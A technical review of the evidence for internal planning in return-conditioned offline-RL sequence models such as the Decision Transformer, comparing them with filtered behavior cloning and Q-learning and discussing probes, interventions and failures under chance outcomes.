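# Evidence for internal planning in return-conditioned and offline-RL sequence models

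## What offline-RL sequence models are and what counts as planning

In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), a program learns to act from a fixed set of recordings, without interacting with the environment during training. An offline-RL sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next element in these recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text, and it acts by predicting an action. Many of these models also take a desired outcome as input, such as a score in a video game, and predict the actions that went together with that outcome in the recordings. The best-known example, the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), uses the architecture behind today's language models to generate actions from a desired return and the past states and actions.

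When such a network plays well, it may be copying its best recordings, joining the first half of one recording to the second half of another, or working out internally what different actions would lead to and choosing accordingly. These processes can produce identical behavior, and the everyday words for them are so loose that two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the network plans.

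### States, trajectories and a delivery robot

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the ordered record of its states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, and the return-to-go is the sum from the current step to the end.

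In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent alternates between acting and learning from the results. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner gets a static dataset instead. The data came from a behavior policy, written β, which may be unknown and may be a mixture of several policies. The aim is still the highest possible return. They argue that this is hard because doing better than the behavior in the dataset requires acting differently from it, so the learner has to predict the results of courses of action that the dataset doesn't contain, and it cannot test those predictions by trying them.

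Take a delivery robot that has to bring a parcel to an office. The reward is 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. At the loading dock the robot can wait, which ends the episode, or drive into a corridor. In the corridor it can turn left, into a storeroom, or right, to the office. The lobby opens onto the same corridor. Human operators have recorded 200 episodes:

- 100 start in the lobby. All of them go through the corridor and turn right, for a return of 1.
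- 100 start at the dock. In 50 the operator waits. In the other 50 the operator drives in, then turns left 45 times and right 5 times.

So only 5 of the 100 dock episodes end in a delivery. (The layout adapts a three-state example from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022); the numbers are illustrative.)

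### Three ways to use the same recordings

Behavior cloning, the simplest method, trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores returns. At the dock, the clone drives into the corridor half the time. In the corridor, it turns right 70% of the time, because the robot did so in 105 of the 150 recorded passages. The corridor looks the same whoever drove into it, so the lobby operators' habits outweigh those of the dock operators. Starting from the dock, the clone therefore delivers 35% of its parcels, seven times the rate of the operators who started there, although nothing in its training favored good outcomes. If the clone gets the whole history of the episode, as a sequence model does, it can distinguish robots that came from the dock. It then turns right 10% of the time and delivers 5% of its parcels, the same rate as the dock operators.

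A variant called filtered behavior cloning keeps only the highest-return part of the data and clones that. Here that leaves the 105 successful episodes. In every dock episode among them, the agent drives in and turns right, so the clone always delivers.

Dynamic programming computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Q-learning, its most familiar form in this field, estimates for each state and action the return that the best continuation would bring:

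Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and γ is a discount on later rewards (1 in this example). The calculation runs backward. Turning right in the corridor is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0, so being in the corridor is worth 1. Driving in from the dock leads to the corridor, so it is also worth 1, while waiting is worth 0. It doesn't matter how rarely the dock operators turned right, because the lobby operators' recordings already show what a right turn leads to. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that current versions using neural networks are often unstable and hard to debug. This instability is much of why researchers looked for something closer to ordinary supervised learning.

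Return conditioning is one such alternative. The network is again trained by supervised prediction, this time to predict the recorded action from the state (or history) and the return that followed. *Decision Titan* (2026) explains that feeding the return-to-go into the Decision Transformer lets a user specify an outcome later. At test time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the user sets a target return, executes the action that the network predicts for it, subtracts the reward received from the target, and repeats. With a target of 1, the robot drives in and turns right.

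So every method except plain cloning solves the problem. Their results would differ from one another if the five lucky dock operators had turned left like their colleagues and no recorded episode from the dock had ended in a delivery.

| Method | Deliveries from the dock, 5 right turns on record | Deliveries from the dock, none on record |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, state only | 35% | 33% |
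| Behavior cloning, whole history | 5% | 0% |
| Filtered behavior cloning (return 1) | 100% | no training data at the dock |
| Return conditioning, target 1 | 100% | no training data for this target |
| Dynamic programming | 100% | 100% |

Return coverage is the probability that the target return occurs in the recorded data from a given state. Between the columns, it fell from 5% to zero at the dock. Dynamic programming needs recordings that cover the individual steps, while the return-conditioned network needs a recording that runs from the current state to the end of the episode and achieves the target return. Given a target of 1 at the dock, a trained network will still output something, but the data no longer determine what that output is.

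### The ideal return-conditioned policy

A return-conditioned network is trained to assign high probability to the recorded action, given the state s and the return g. If it learned this task perfectly, with unlimited data and a flexible enough architecture, it would output P(a | s, g), the true frequency of each action among recorded episodes that passed through s and had return g.

Bayes' rule takes this frequency apart. The probability that an operator in state s takes action a and ends up with return g can be written in two ways:

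P(a, g | s) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a)

P(a, g | s) = P(g | s) · P(a | s, g)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(g | s) gives the policy:

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The first factor is how often the operators took the action. The fraction is how often the requested return followed that action, divided by how often it followed the state overall. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write that the policy "re-weights the behavior based on the distribution of future returns". At the dock, with the five right turns restored to the data and a target of 1, driving in gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 1, and waiting gets 0. For a target of 0, waiting gets 0.5 × 1 / 0.95, or 53%, and driving in gets 47%. With the second version of the data, the denominator for a target of 1 is zero, so the formula is undefined.

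In this formula, P(g | s, a) is the probability that the operators reached the target g after taking action a in state s. It is 10% for driving in because the operators turned right afterwards only 10% of the time, although a robot that drove in and then turned right would deliver every time. Dynamic programming would take a maximum over the later actions, but this formula does not. It neither generates nor evaluates possible courses of action, and an action that the operators never took in a state keeps probability zero whatever the target. In the robot's world this does no harm as long as some operator succeeded, because the network applies the same filter again when the robot reaches the corridor. It becomes a problem when successes are very rare or when luck decides the outcome.

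So a perfect learner needs some prediction of the future, but it does not need to search over new action sequences. It does not even have to represent the forecast separately, since it only has to output the product. Given the formula, we should expect a return-conditioned model to respond sensibly to different targets, so that behavior alone is not evidence of planning.

The formula specifies which outputs go with which inputs, but not how the network computes them. In a building it has never seen, a network might estimate P(g | s, a) from surface regularities, or it might simulate in its activations what a typical operator would do next. If the operators were good planners, it could be difficult to predict their choices in unfamiliar buildings without planning. Knowing that a network was trained by supervised imitation therefore does not settle whether it plans.

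### Imitation, stitching and internal planning

A network is best described as imitating if the recorded action frequencies, given everything the network sees, account for what it does. By that standard, the ideal return-conditioned policy is a selective imitator. The test is to train behavior cloning and filtered behavior cloning on the same recordings and look for something the network does that the clones do not.

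Stitching means combining parts of different recorded trajectories into behavior that no single trajectory shows. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can probably learn from these to make one with onions and carrots. A test of stitching needs a starting point from which no recorded trajectory reaches the requested return, and recordings that together contain every step needed to reach it. The second version of the robot data meets both conditions. But the table shows that a state-only clone, which ignores outcomes, still delivers a third of its parcels there, so a few deliveries from the dock would prove little. A convincing test must also include recordings that make copying the most common action fail, so that the model can succeed only by taking the outcome into account.

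Stitching also doesn't require planning. After dynamic programming has run, the robot can store the results in a two-line table: at the dock, drive in; in the corridor, turn right. The robot can then stitch perfectly by looking up each action in this table, without considering what might happen next.

For planning itself the most usable definition comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and they require of an agent that plans that it

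1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is influenced by them when it acts.

Planning is internal when all of this happens inside the network. At the dock, the network would have to represent something like "drive in, then turn right", encode that this ends in a delivery while "drive in, then turn left" does not, and drive in for that reason. This definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually add that the agent must consult an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences somehow, so their definition can apply to a network even if nobody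 built such a component into it.

They also count only planning at decision time. This excludes background planning, in which an agent uses a world model to improve its policy during training and then never consults it again. The exclusion matters because a cached policy, which has stored good answers, can behave as if it planned. On familiar states, no observer could tell the two-line table from a robot that thinks each delivery through. Planning is more likely if the agent copes when someone blocks a route just before the test, or if it solves more problems when given extra time to compute before moving. Yet Bush and colleagues treat even these signs as insufficient, since other mechanisms could produce them in a particular environment. This strict standard is probably right for networks trained on millions of examples, which have had ample opportunity to learn rules of thumb.

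Explicit search raises the opposite difficulty, because the system clearly plans but it is unclear which part does the planning. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) splits planning into a world model, which predicts the consequences of hypothetical actions, and a planner, which generates, evaluates and improves candidate action sequences. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, the programmers supplied both the rules of the game and the search procedure. Its successor MuZero learned its own model of the game but kept a handwritten search. Such a system plans as a whole, but its success isn't evidence that the network inside it would plan without the search. The 2026 paper describes an in-between case, in which the planner is itself a trained network that repeatedly revises a plan by running it through the world model, but the designers specified this loop.

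Look-ahead is weaker than internal planning. A network looks ahead if it represents particular future moves and uses them to choose the present one, even if it doesn't compare alternatives or evaluate their outcomes. In the literature on language models, "planning" often means something closer to look-ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as having an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the study's 14-billion-parameter model represents *accountant* and therefore writes "an" rather than "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar pair of conditions. Both definitions require proof of causal influence, which covers the third of the conditions above and part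 of the first, but neither requires the model to compare a word like *accountant* with alternatives.

### What probes and interventions can establish

Since behavior cannot settle the matter, researchers look at activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. They start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the robot's next turn, from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in readable form, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the quantity, or a powerful probe may compute the answer on its own. Even if the information is there, it can be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

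The risk is acute when probing for future actions, because a competent agent's current state often determines them. If a robot always drives in and turns right, any activation that encodes "at the dock, target 1" lets a probe predict the right turn. The two-line table would pass this test. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point with a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, even though the task doesn't require planning. One partial safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. Another, which Bush and colleagues use, is to train the probe on the raw observation instead of the activations. If it does equally well there, its accuracy on the activations is not evidence about the network.

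An intervention goes further by changing the activations or weights and observing what happens to behavior. If w is the direction along which a linear probe reads its quantity from an activation vector h, researchers can erase what lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They can also copy the relevant part of the activations from one situation into another, or add a multiple of w to push the network toward a different reading. If adding "turn left" at the dock makes the robot turn left later, the representation causally influenced the action. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision transformers that count objects, shows that the two kinds of evidence can disagree. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations corresponding to the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing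 them flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

Intervention results can also mislead. An unchanged output does not prove that the network wasn't using the information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another path. A changed output may result from unintended damage to other information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews earlier findings that erasure can leave part of the target property behind, and that much of an intervention's effect can come from harm to related properties.

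Bush and colleagues use these tools to test their three conditions. They use probes to look for represented plans and interventions to check that the plans steer behavior. They have no equally direct test for the middle condition, evaluation. Instead, they look for signs that the network drops or repairs a bad plan as its computation proceeds, and they describe this evidence as qualitative. They applied the procedure to a recurrent network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, with no target return, and concluded that it plans. For a return-conditioned model, a readable future action would not be enough evidence, since the Bayes formula already requires some forecast. Researchers would have to find candidate sequences that the network rates by their consequences, and show that altering the ratings changes its choice.

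## The Decision Transformer and how much of it is imitation

Chen and colleagues designed the Decision Transformer to get good behavior out of recordings of mixed quality without dynamic programming. It often beat both Q-learning methods and plain behavior cloning, but filtered behavior cloning, which copies only the best recordings, was much harder to beat. That comparison is the main reason to doubt that the model does more than imitate selectively.

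### How the model turns recordings into actions

A transformer, such as the GPT network that Chen and colleagues adapted, reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In the Decision Transformer each time step supplies three tokens, a return-to-go, a state and an action:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

The return comes first in each triplet, so the network can use it when predicting the action. Learned layers convert returns, states and actions into vectors of equal length and add information about the time step. The network receives the most recent K steps, or 3K tokens, and a mask hides everything after the point of prediction.

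At every state token, the network predicts the action that came next. For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, training minimizes the squared difference between the recorded action and the predicted one:

L = average over t of ‖aₜ − π(last K returns, last K states, last K−1 actions)‖²

For games with a few possible moves, training uses cross-entropy, which penalizes the network for giving the recorded move a low probability. In both cases the loss covers only actions. The network could also learn to predict states and returns, but Chen and colleagues did not find that this improved performance. So the standard model never has to output a forecast, although computing one internally might help it pick the right action.

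At test time the user's target serves as the first return token, and a program subtracts each reward to get the next one:

R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ − rₜ

If the target is 100 points and the agent scores 5, the next return token is 95. The Decision Transformer produces each action in one pass through the network. No surrounding code generates or compares alternatives, so any planning has to happen inside that pass.

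The basic idea predates the Decision Transformer by two years. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) used supervised learning to train networks to follow commands such as "obtain so much total reward in so much time." The method is called upside-down because the desired reward is an input and the action is the output. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) gives the full algorithm, which counts down the remaining reward, as the Decision Transformer does, and also the remaining time. Its agents collect new episodes as they learn, so it is not an offline method. Otherwise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods differ in practice mainly in architecture and in how much history the network receives.

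### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce the model with the example that looks most like planning. An agent has to reach a goal node in a graph of 20 nodes with one-way connections. It gets a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The model was trained only on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, yet it found paths close to the shortest possible length.

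According to the paper's appendix, this model differs from the one in the other experiments. It predicts returns as well as actions, and a handwritten rule helps to choose the return that it then tries to achieve:

1. The network assigns a probability to each possible number of remaining steps k.
2. A program multiplies this probability by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T is the maximum length of 10, and chooses a value of k from the result.
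3. The network receives that value as its return token and predicts the next node.

The exponent makes the rule strongly favor short paths. If the network assigns three and six steps equal probability, the program gives three steps (8/5)¹⁰, or about 110, times as much weight. So the network estimates which path lengths are realistic and which move goes with each, but the preference for short paths comes from the programmers. The combined system does some of what a planner does, since it generates possible outcomes and selects among them, but the selection happens outside the network. None of the other experiments uses this rule.

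According to the appendix, 15.8% of the generated paths were not part of any recorded walk, so the model had joined pieces of different walks. The other 84.2% were already in the data, and the model only had to pick them out. Even the new paths do not require look-ahead. With only 20 nodes, a network can easily memorize roughly how far each one is from the goal and always move to the neighbor closest to it, much as the delivery robot can stitch using a two-line table.

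### Filtered behavior cloning as a rival

A second experiment, Key-to-Door, seems to require longer foresight. The agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key two rooms earlier. The recordings are again random walks, few of which succeed. Trained on 10,000 of them, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a dynamic-programming method that keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the data, succeeded in 13.3%. CQL has to pass the value of the door back step by step through the empty room, while the Decision Transformer gets the outcome of the whole episode as a label on every step.

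Chen and colleagues then trained an ordinary behavior-cloning model on only the successful episodes, and it succeeded 95.1% of the time. All of those episodes include picking up the key, because success requires it. The model therefore learns to pick up the key without needing to represent the door or the key's purpose. The Decision Transformer may represent more than that, but its success rate is not evidence that it does.

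In the same environment, the team modified the model to predict the return instead of receiving it as input, to test whether a transformer can assess how an episode is going. Its estimated probability of success changed as the episode unfolded, and its attention concentrated on the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door. A transformer can evidently learn to forecast outcomes from this kind of data, but the researchers trained this version to do so, and it evaluates the episode so far. They did not test whether it compares possible future actions, or whether the standard model forecasts outcomes before it acts.

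The comparison with filtered cloning gave the same result on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. Most of its control tasks are to make a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker or a flat "half-cheetah" run forward. Scores range from 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert. Cloning the best 10% of the episodes averaged 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 39.5 for cloning all the data. Chen and colleagues concluded that their model can focus on a particular subset of the data after training on all of it.

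This is what we would expect from the Bayes formula for the ideal return-conditioned policy, since a perfect learner is in effect a clone that filters its data separately in every state. Filtered cloning uses a coarser filter, applied once to whole episodes. The two can differ when an episode begins badly and ends well, because filtered cloning discards the episode while a return-conditioned network can learn from its second half.

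This difference disappears if all the reward comes at the end, since the return-to-go then stays the same throughout an episode. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that the return token in such tasks only marks which training episodes are good, so the model should end up close to a filtered clone. They tested this on nine D4RL datasets after moving each episode's reward to its last step. Filtered cloning averaged 78.2 and the Decision Transformer 75.4, and the clone did better on seven of the nine. The standard deviations were about 6 points, so the averages don't clearly separate the two methods. But the clone was a plain feedforward network with half as many parameters, and the transformer took about three times as long to train.

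Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) had earlier built and carefully tuned their own filtered behavior cloning model in *RvS*, with much the same result on D4RL. They took most of their Decision Transformer scores from the original paper, so the new scores in that comparison are mostly those of the cloning model.

| Task | Cloning all data | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | Reported by |
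|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL control, 8 datasets | 39.5 | 56.7 | 56.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 39.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | Emmons and colleagues |
| D4RL locomotion, 9 datasets, reward at the end | 38.7 | 78.2 | 75.4 | Omori and colleagues |
| Robot arm (Robomimic), 2 tasks | 45% | 89% | 86% | Omori and colleagues |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 episodes | 1.6% | 95.1% | 94.6% | Chen and colleagues |
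| Atari Breakout, 1% of the data | 138.9 | 108.2 | 267.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| Atari Pong, 1% of the data | 85.2 | 72.7 | 106.1 | Chen and colleagues |

Equal scores do not prove that two networks work in the same way. The locomotion tasks also give a planner little advantage, because the right torque depends mostly on the robot's current posture and speed, so a planner and a selective clone could easily tie. The ties do show that one cannot infer planning from the Decision Transformer's scores on these tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly places the model closer to conditional behavior cloning and describes it as limited by what its data cover.

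The Atari games are the exception. Chen and colleagues trained on 500,000 steps per game, 1% of a Q-learning agent's recorded experience. In Breakout, on a scale where 100 is the score of a professional human player, cloning the best 10% of the data scored 28.5, the best 25% scored 73.5 and the best 40% scored 108.2, the figure in the table. Cloning all of the data scored 138.9, and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, though with a standard deviation of 97.5. So filtered cloning does not account for the Decision Transformer's score here.

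A shortage of examples fits the pattern better than planning does. The clone improved each time it got more data, even though the added episodes were worse. A network that plays from raw images needs many examples just to learn what is on the screen, and a strict filter throws most of them away. The Decision Transformer can learn to interpret the images from all the episodes and still single out the good ones. A fairer comparison would be with a clone trained on all the episodes and then fine-tuned on the best ones, which Chen and colleagues did not include.

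Emmons and colleagues saw filtering fail in a similar way on a small set of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen. Every demonstration completes all the tasks, and plain behavioral cloning scored 65.0. Cloning only the top tenth of the data scored 4.0. Their return-conditioned network scored 1.5, so return conditioning does not reliably help when data is scarce.

### When the model is the better choice

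How good the Decision Transformer looks also depends on which method it is compared with. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared it with CQL and plain cloning. On D4RL with the original rewards, CQL scored 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. When the researchers moved all the reward to the end of each episode, CQL fell to 40.8 while the Decision Transformer stayed at 76.6. The recorded states and actions were identical, so the change cannot reflect a harder task for the agent. The researchers write that a likely reason is that CQL has to carry the reward back over more steps, while the Decision Transformer has the return available at each state.

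The researchers concluded that the Decision Transformer is substantially better than CQL and plain behavior cloning when rewards are sparse or the data are poor. With human demonstrations, behavior cloning did best, with a success rate of 91.3% against 83.1% on recordings from a proficient operator. CQL was the most robust when they combined poor data with a lot of randomness.

The evidence for the Decision Transformer's advantage with sparse rewards therefore came from a comparison that lacked a separate filtered clone. Omori and colleagues used the same set-up, added the filtered clone, and found that the advantage disappeared. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data alone. It averaged 72.9 on D4RL, slightly below the 75.4 of the one trained on all the data, which may mean that the model learns something useful from bad episodes. On the robot-arm tasks, the filtered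 version did better, with 91% against 86%. The D4RL gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the robot-arm gap is about as large as that variation.

### Simpler networks and the role of history

If the Decision Transformer's results depended on sophisticated internal computation, replacing the transformer with a much simpler network should lower its scores. Emmons and colleagues replaced it with a feedforward network with two hidden layers and no memory, whose only inputs are the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. It averaged 54.7 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, against 57.0 for the Decision Transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* takes this as a sign that return conditioning matters more than the transformer. The simpler network's size and regularization still needed careful tuning, and Emmons and colleagues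 point out that it has to represent a range of policies, including the bad ones that go with low returns.

In *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?*, Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. When the task was to keep a simulated pendulum upright, the LSTM averaged 985 points and the Decision Transformer 455, while the recorded expert always earned 1,000. A transformer is evidently not necessary for this kind of control, and it gave no advantage here.

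In Atari, again by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that cutting the model's context from the last 30 steps to just the current one lowered its score from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. They suggest that the history helps because the data mix many policies, and past actions may help the model identify which of them it is continuing. In the delivery example, a clone with access to the history could likewise tell whether it was copying an operator from the dock or one from the lobby. This use of memory makes imitation more precise without requiring look-ahead. The drop in scores therefore doesn't show that the model plans, since the context contains only the past, and an agent can plan from the present state alone if that state contains everything relevant.

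The benefit of history depends on the task. Bhargava and colleagues found that more than one step of context did not help on D4RL, while Atari scores were highest with 64 steps.

The context also contains a series of past return tokens, and one might imagine that the model uses them to keep track of progress toward its target. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, show that in the standard setting they are redundant. Two successive return tokens differ by the reward received in between:

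R̂ₜ₋₁ − R̂ₜ = rₜ₋₁

A series of K return tokens is therefore equivalent to the latest one plus K−1 past rewards. Only the latest token concerns the future. The past rewards add nothing if the observations and actions already contain all the available information about the current state. They do add information in some tasks, such as those where the reward reveals something the agent cannot observe. They might also make learning easier when two states look almost alike but give very different rewards.

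Wang and colleagues built a version of the Decision Transformer in which the transformer reads only observations and actions. The latest return is added afterward, by rescaling and shifting the vector from which a small final network predicts the action. This raised the average score over nine D4RL datasets from 75.0 to 82.6, though a single hopper dataset accounted for nearly half of the gain. Hiding the old return tokens from an ordinary Decision Transformer raised the average only to 75.3, so most of the improvement must come from the new way of feeding in the return.

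In this design, the transformer finishes its computation before the current target return is added, so it cannot search for actions that would lead to that return. At most, it could prepare options for several possible returns or guess the target from the agent's earlier actions. The target affects the action only through one linear layer and the small network after it. This is good evidence that high scores on D4RL do not require planning toward the target, though it does not show what the original model computes.

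### Requested and achieved returns

An agent that scores roughly 50 or 100 points when a user asks for that many seems to understand consequences. Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and plotted the return the model achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in Pong and on the half-cheetah and walker tasks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model still responded to targets above the best episode in its data, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate.

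The correlation is not evidence of planning, because the ideal selective imitator shows it too. Extrapolation is harder to explain as selective imitation, because no recorded episode has a return as high as the one requested. But points in Seaquest add up over many similar encounters, so an agent that consistently plays each encounter as the recorded players did at their best can outscore all of them without predicting anything beyond the current one. The network might also have learned how play changes as the return rises and continued that trend.

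Later tests make the original curves look less typical. Emmons and colleagues trained their feedforward network on walker data from two sources, a mediocre policy and an expert. Whatever target return they set, the network achieved a return near one of the two levels in the data. They describe it as apparently "mimicking a subset of the demonstrations". An agent that understood well how its actions produce reward could have reached a return between the two levels by walking a little more slowly than the expert.

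Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested target returns above the maximum in the data. On walker tasks, the Decision Transformer's performance held steady at these targets, while the feedforward network's could drop sharply. They suspected that the transformer's attention can ignore a return token with an unfamiliar value, which a feedforward network cannot do when the return is part of its only input. To test this, they merged each return with its state into a single token. The modified transformer followed the target closely, but its performance fell quickly once the target left the familiar range. At least on these tasks, the Decision Transformer therefore seems to hold steady at very high targets because it ignores them.

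Siebenborn and colleagues, however, found that the target return had no effect on the achieved return in any of their pendulum tasks, for either the transformer or the LSTM. This is unsurprising for the expert recordings of the simplest task. Every episode there has the same return, so a network can't learn how episodes with other returns would differ.

Bhargava and colleagues isolated the effect of the return token by removing it from a Decision Transformer that saw only one step at a time. On a task where a robot arm had to move a can, with data from a mixture of good and bad policies, success fell from 92.8% to 48.7%. With demonstrations from a proficient human, whose returns hardly vary, it fell only from 96% to 94.6%. The token helps when the data contain both good and bad episodes, as one would expect if it selects which behavior to copy.

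Two further papers find that the target return only loosely controls the actual return, even where returns do vary. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) observes that the original model cannot align its actual return with the target, and proposes a redesign to reduce the error. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports a significant gap between target and actual returns for several variants of the model, and almost no sensitivity to the target on the half-cheetah, one of the tasks where the 2021 curves were nearly perfect.

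According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the target above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the model toward its best behavior. The countdown then no longer measures the return that remains to be earned. The choice of target can still matter a great deal. On the walker data from two sources, Emmons and colleagues got a return of about 70 with a target of 100, and about 105 with a target of 110. They tuned the target separately for each task and regard choosing it without testing it in the environment as an unsolved problem. So the researchers who set the target do part of the selection that makes a return-conditioned agent look purposeful.

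## Where conditioning on a desired return fails

Copying the actions that accompanied a high return works only if those actions, rather than luck, produced the return, and if such returns occur often enough to learn from. If luck produced the return, even a perfectly trained network can choose actions that a planner would reject. If high returns are too rare, the network may need an impossibly large number of recorded trajectories, even in a deterministic environment.

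### A bet that looks good in hindsight

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem of luck with a one-decision game. The player can take a guaranteed reward or make one of two bets, each of which wins half the time.

| Action | Possible returns | Average return | Ideal probability for target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bet | 5 or −15 | −5 | 0 |
| Small bet | 1 or −6 | −2.5 | 1/3 |
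| Safe payment | always 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The recorded player chose at random, taking each action a third of the time. Half of all recorded episodes therefore end with a return of 1, namely all the safe ones and half of the small bets. If a user now asks for a return of 1, the Bayes formula for the ideal return-conditioned policy gives

P(small bet | return 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3

The ideal policy makes the small bet a third of the time and takes the safe payment otherwise. Its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17, although the safe payment always returns the 1 that the user asked for. Every other target gives a lower average return. Only the large bet returns 5, so a user who asks for 5 gets −5 on average, less than the −2.17 that the random player earned.

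More data does not help, because the formula depends only on proportions. Among 300 recorded episodes, we should expect about 150 with a return of 1, of which 50 are small bets. With 300 million episodes, small bets would still make up about a third of those with a return of 1, so the network would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. The data also include the lost bets, but these are labeled −6, and the network learns nothing from them about what to do when the target is 1.

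Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game. Even with the best target return, its average score was −0.02 (standard deviation 0.24 across three training runs), which is consistent with the calculation. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the dynamic-programming method from the earlier comparisons, scored 1, the maximum.

Filtered behavior cloning has the same problem. Keeping only the episodes with a return of at least 1 leaves large bets, small bets and safe payments in the ratio 1:1:2, and a clone of those episodes would average about −1.4. Always taking the return-conditioned policy's most probable action works here, because that action is the safe payment, but this depends on how often the recorded player chose each action. If the player had made the small bet more than twice as often as taking the safe payment, the small bet would be the most probable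 action.

### Why training does not favor the planner's choice

A planner that wants a high return would compare the actions by their average results. It would choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ g · P(g | s, a), summed over all possible returns g

The ideal return-conditioned policy uses only one of these probabilities, the one for the requested return. For the small bet, it uses the 50% chance of reaching 1 but not the 50% chance of losing 6.

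Training even penalizes a network that plays this game well. Suppose that, for a target of 1, a network gives the safe payment a probability of 99% and the small bet 1%. A third of the recorded actions with that label are small bets, so the network's average cross-entropy loss over all actions with that label is about 1.54. The network that bets a third of the time has a loss of 0.64, the lowest possible, so gradient descent would make the first network bet more often, even though it plays better.

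The example shows that a network can be trained well on this objective and still not make the decisions a planner would. The network could still be looking ahead, since it has to estimate how likely each action is to lead to the requested return. Avoiding the bet would not prove that a network plans, because CQL avoids it by looking up averages it learned in training.

The two rules differ little in a deterministic environment, because a sequence of actions that produced a return once will produce it again. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests, including Atari games and the simulated robots of D4RL, are deterministic or nearly so. The Decision Transformer's scores on those tests therefore don't show whether it averages over chance outcomes.

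### Outcomes that a model can reliably achieve

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which outcomes conditioning can deliver. The outcome, written z, can be a return, a final position or any other quantity computed from the trajectory τ by a function I(τ). The theorem assumes that z occurs in the data and that the network has learned the recorded action frequencies perfectly, given z and the full history of the episode. Such a network achieves z every time if and only if

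P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z)

In words, once we know everything that has happened so far, learning that the episode will end in z must not help us predict the next state. The small bet violates this condition because it wins half the time overall but every time in the episodes with a return of 1. The network's training examples for that return therefore include only small bets that won, although the small bets it makes when acting can lose.

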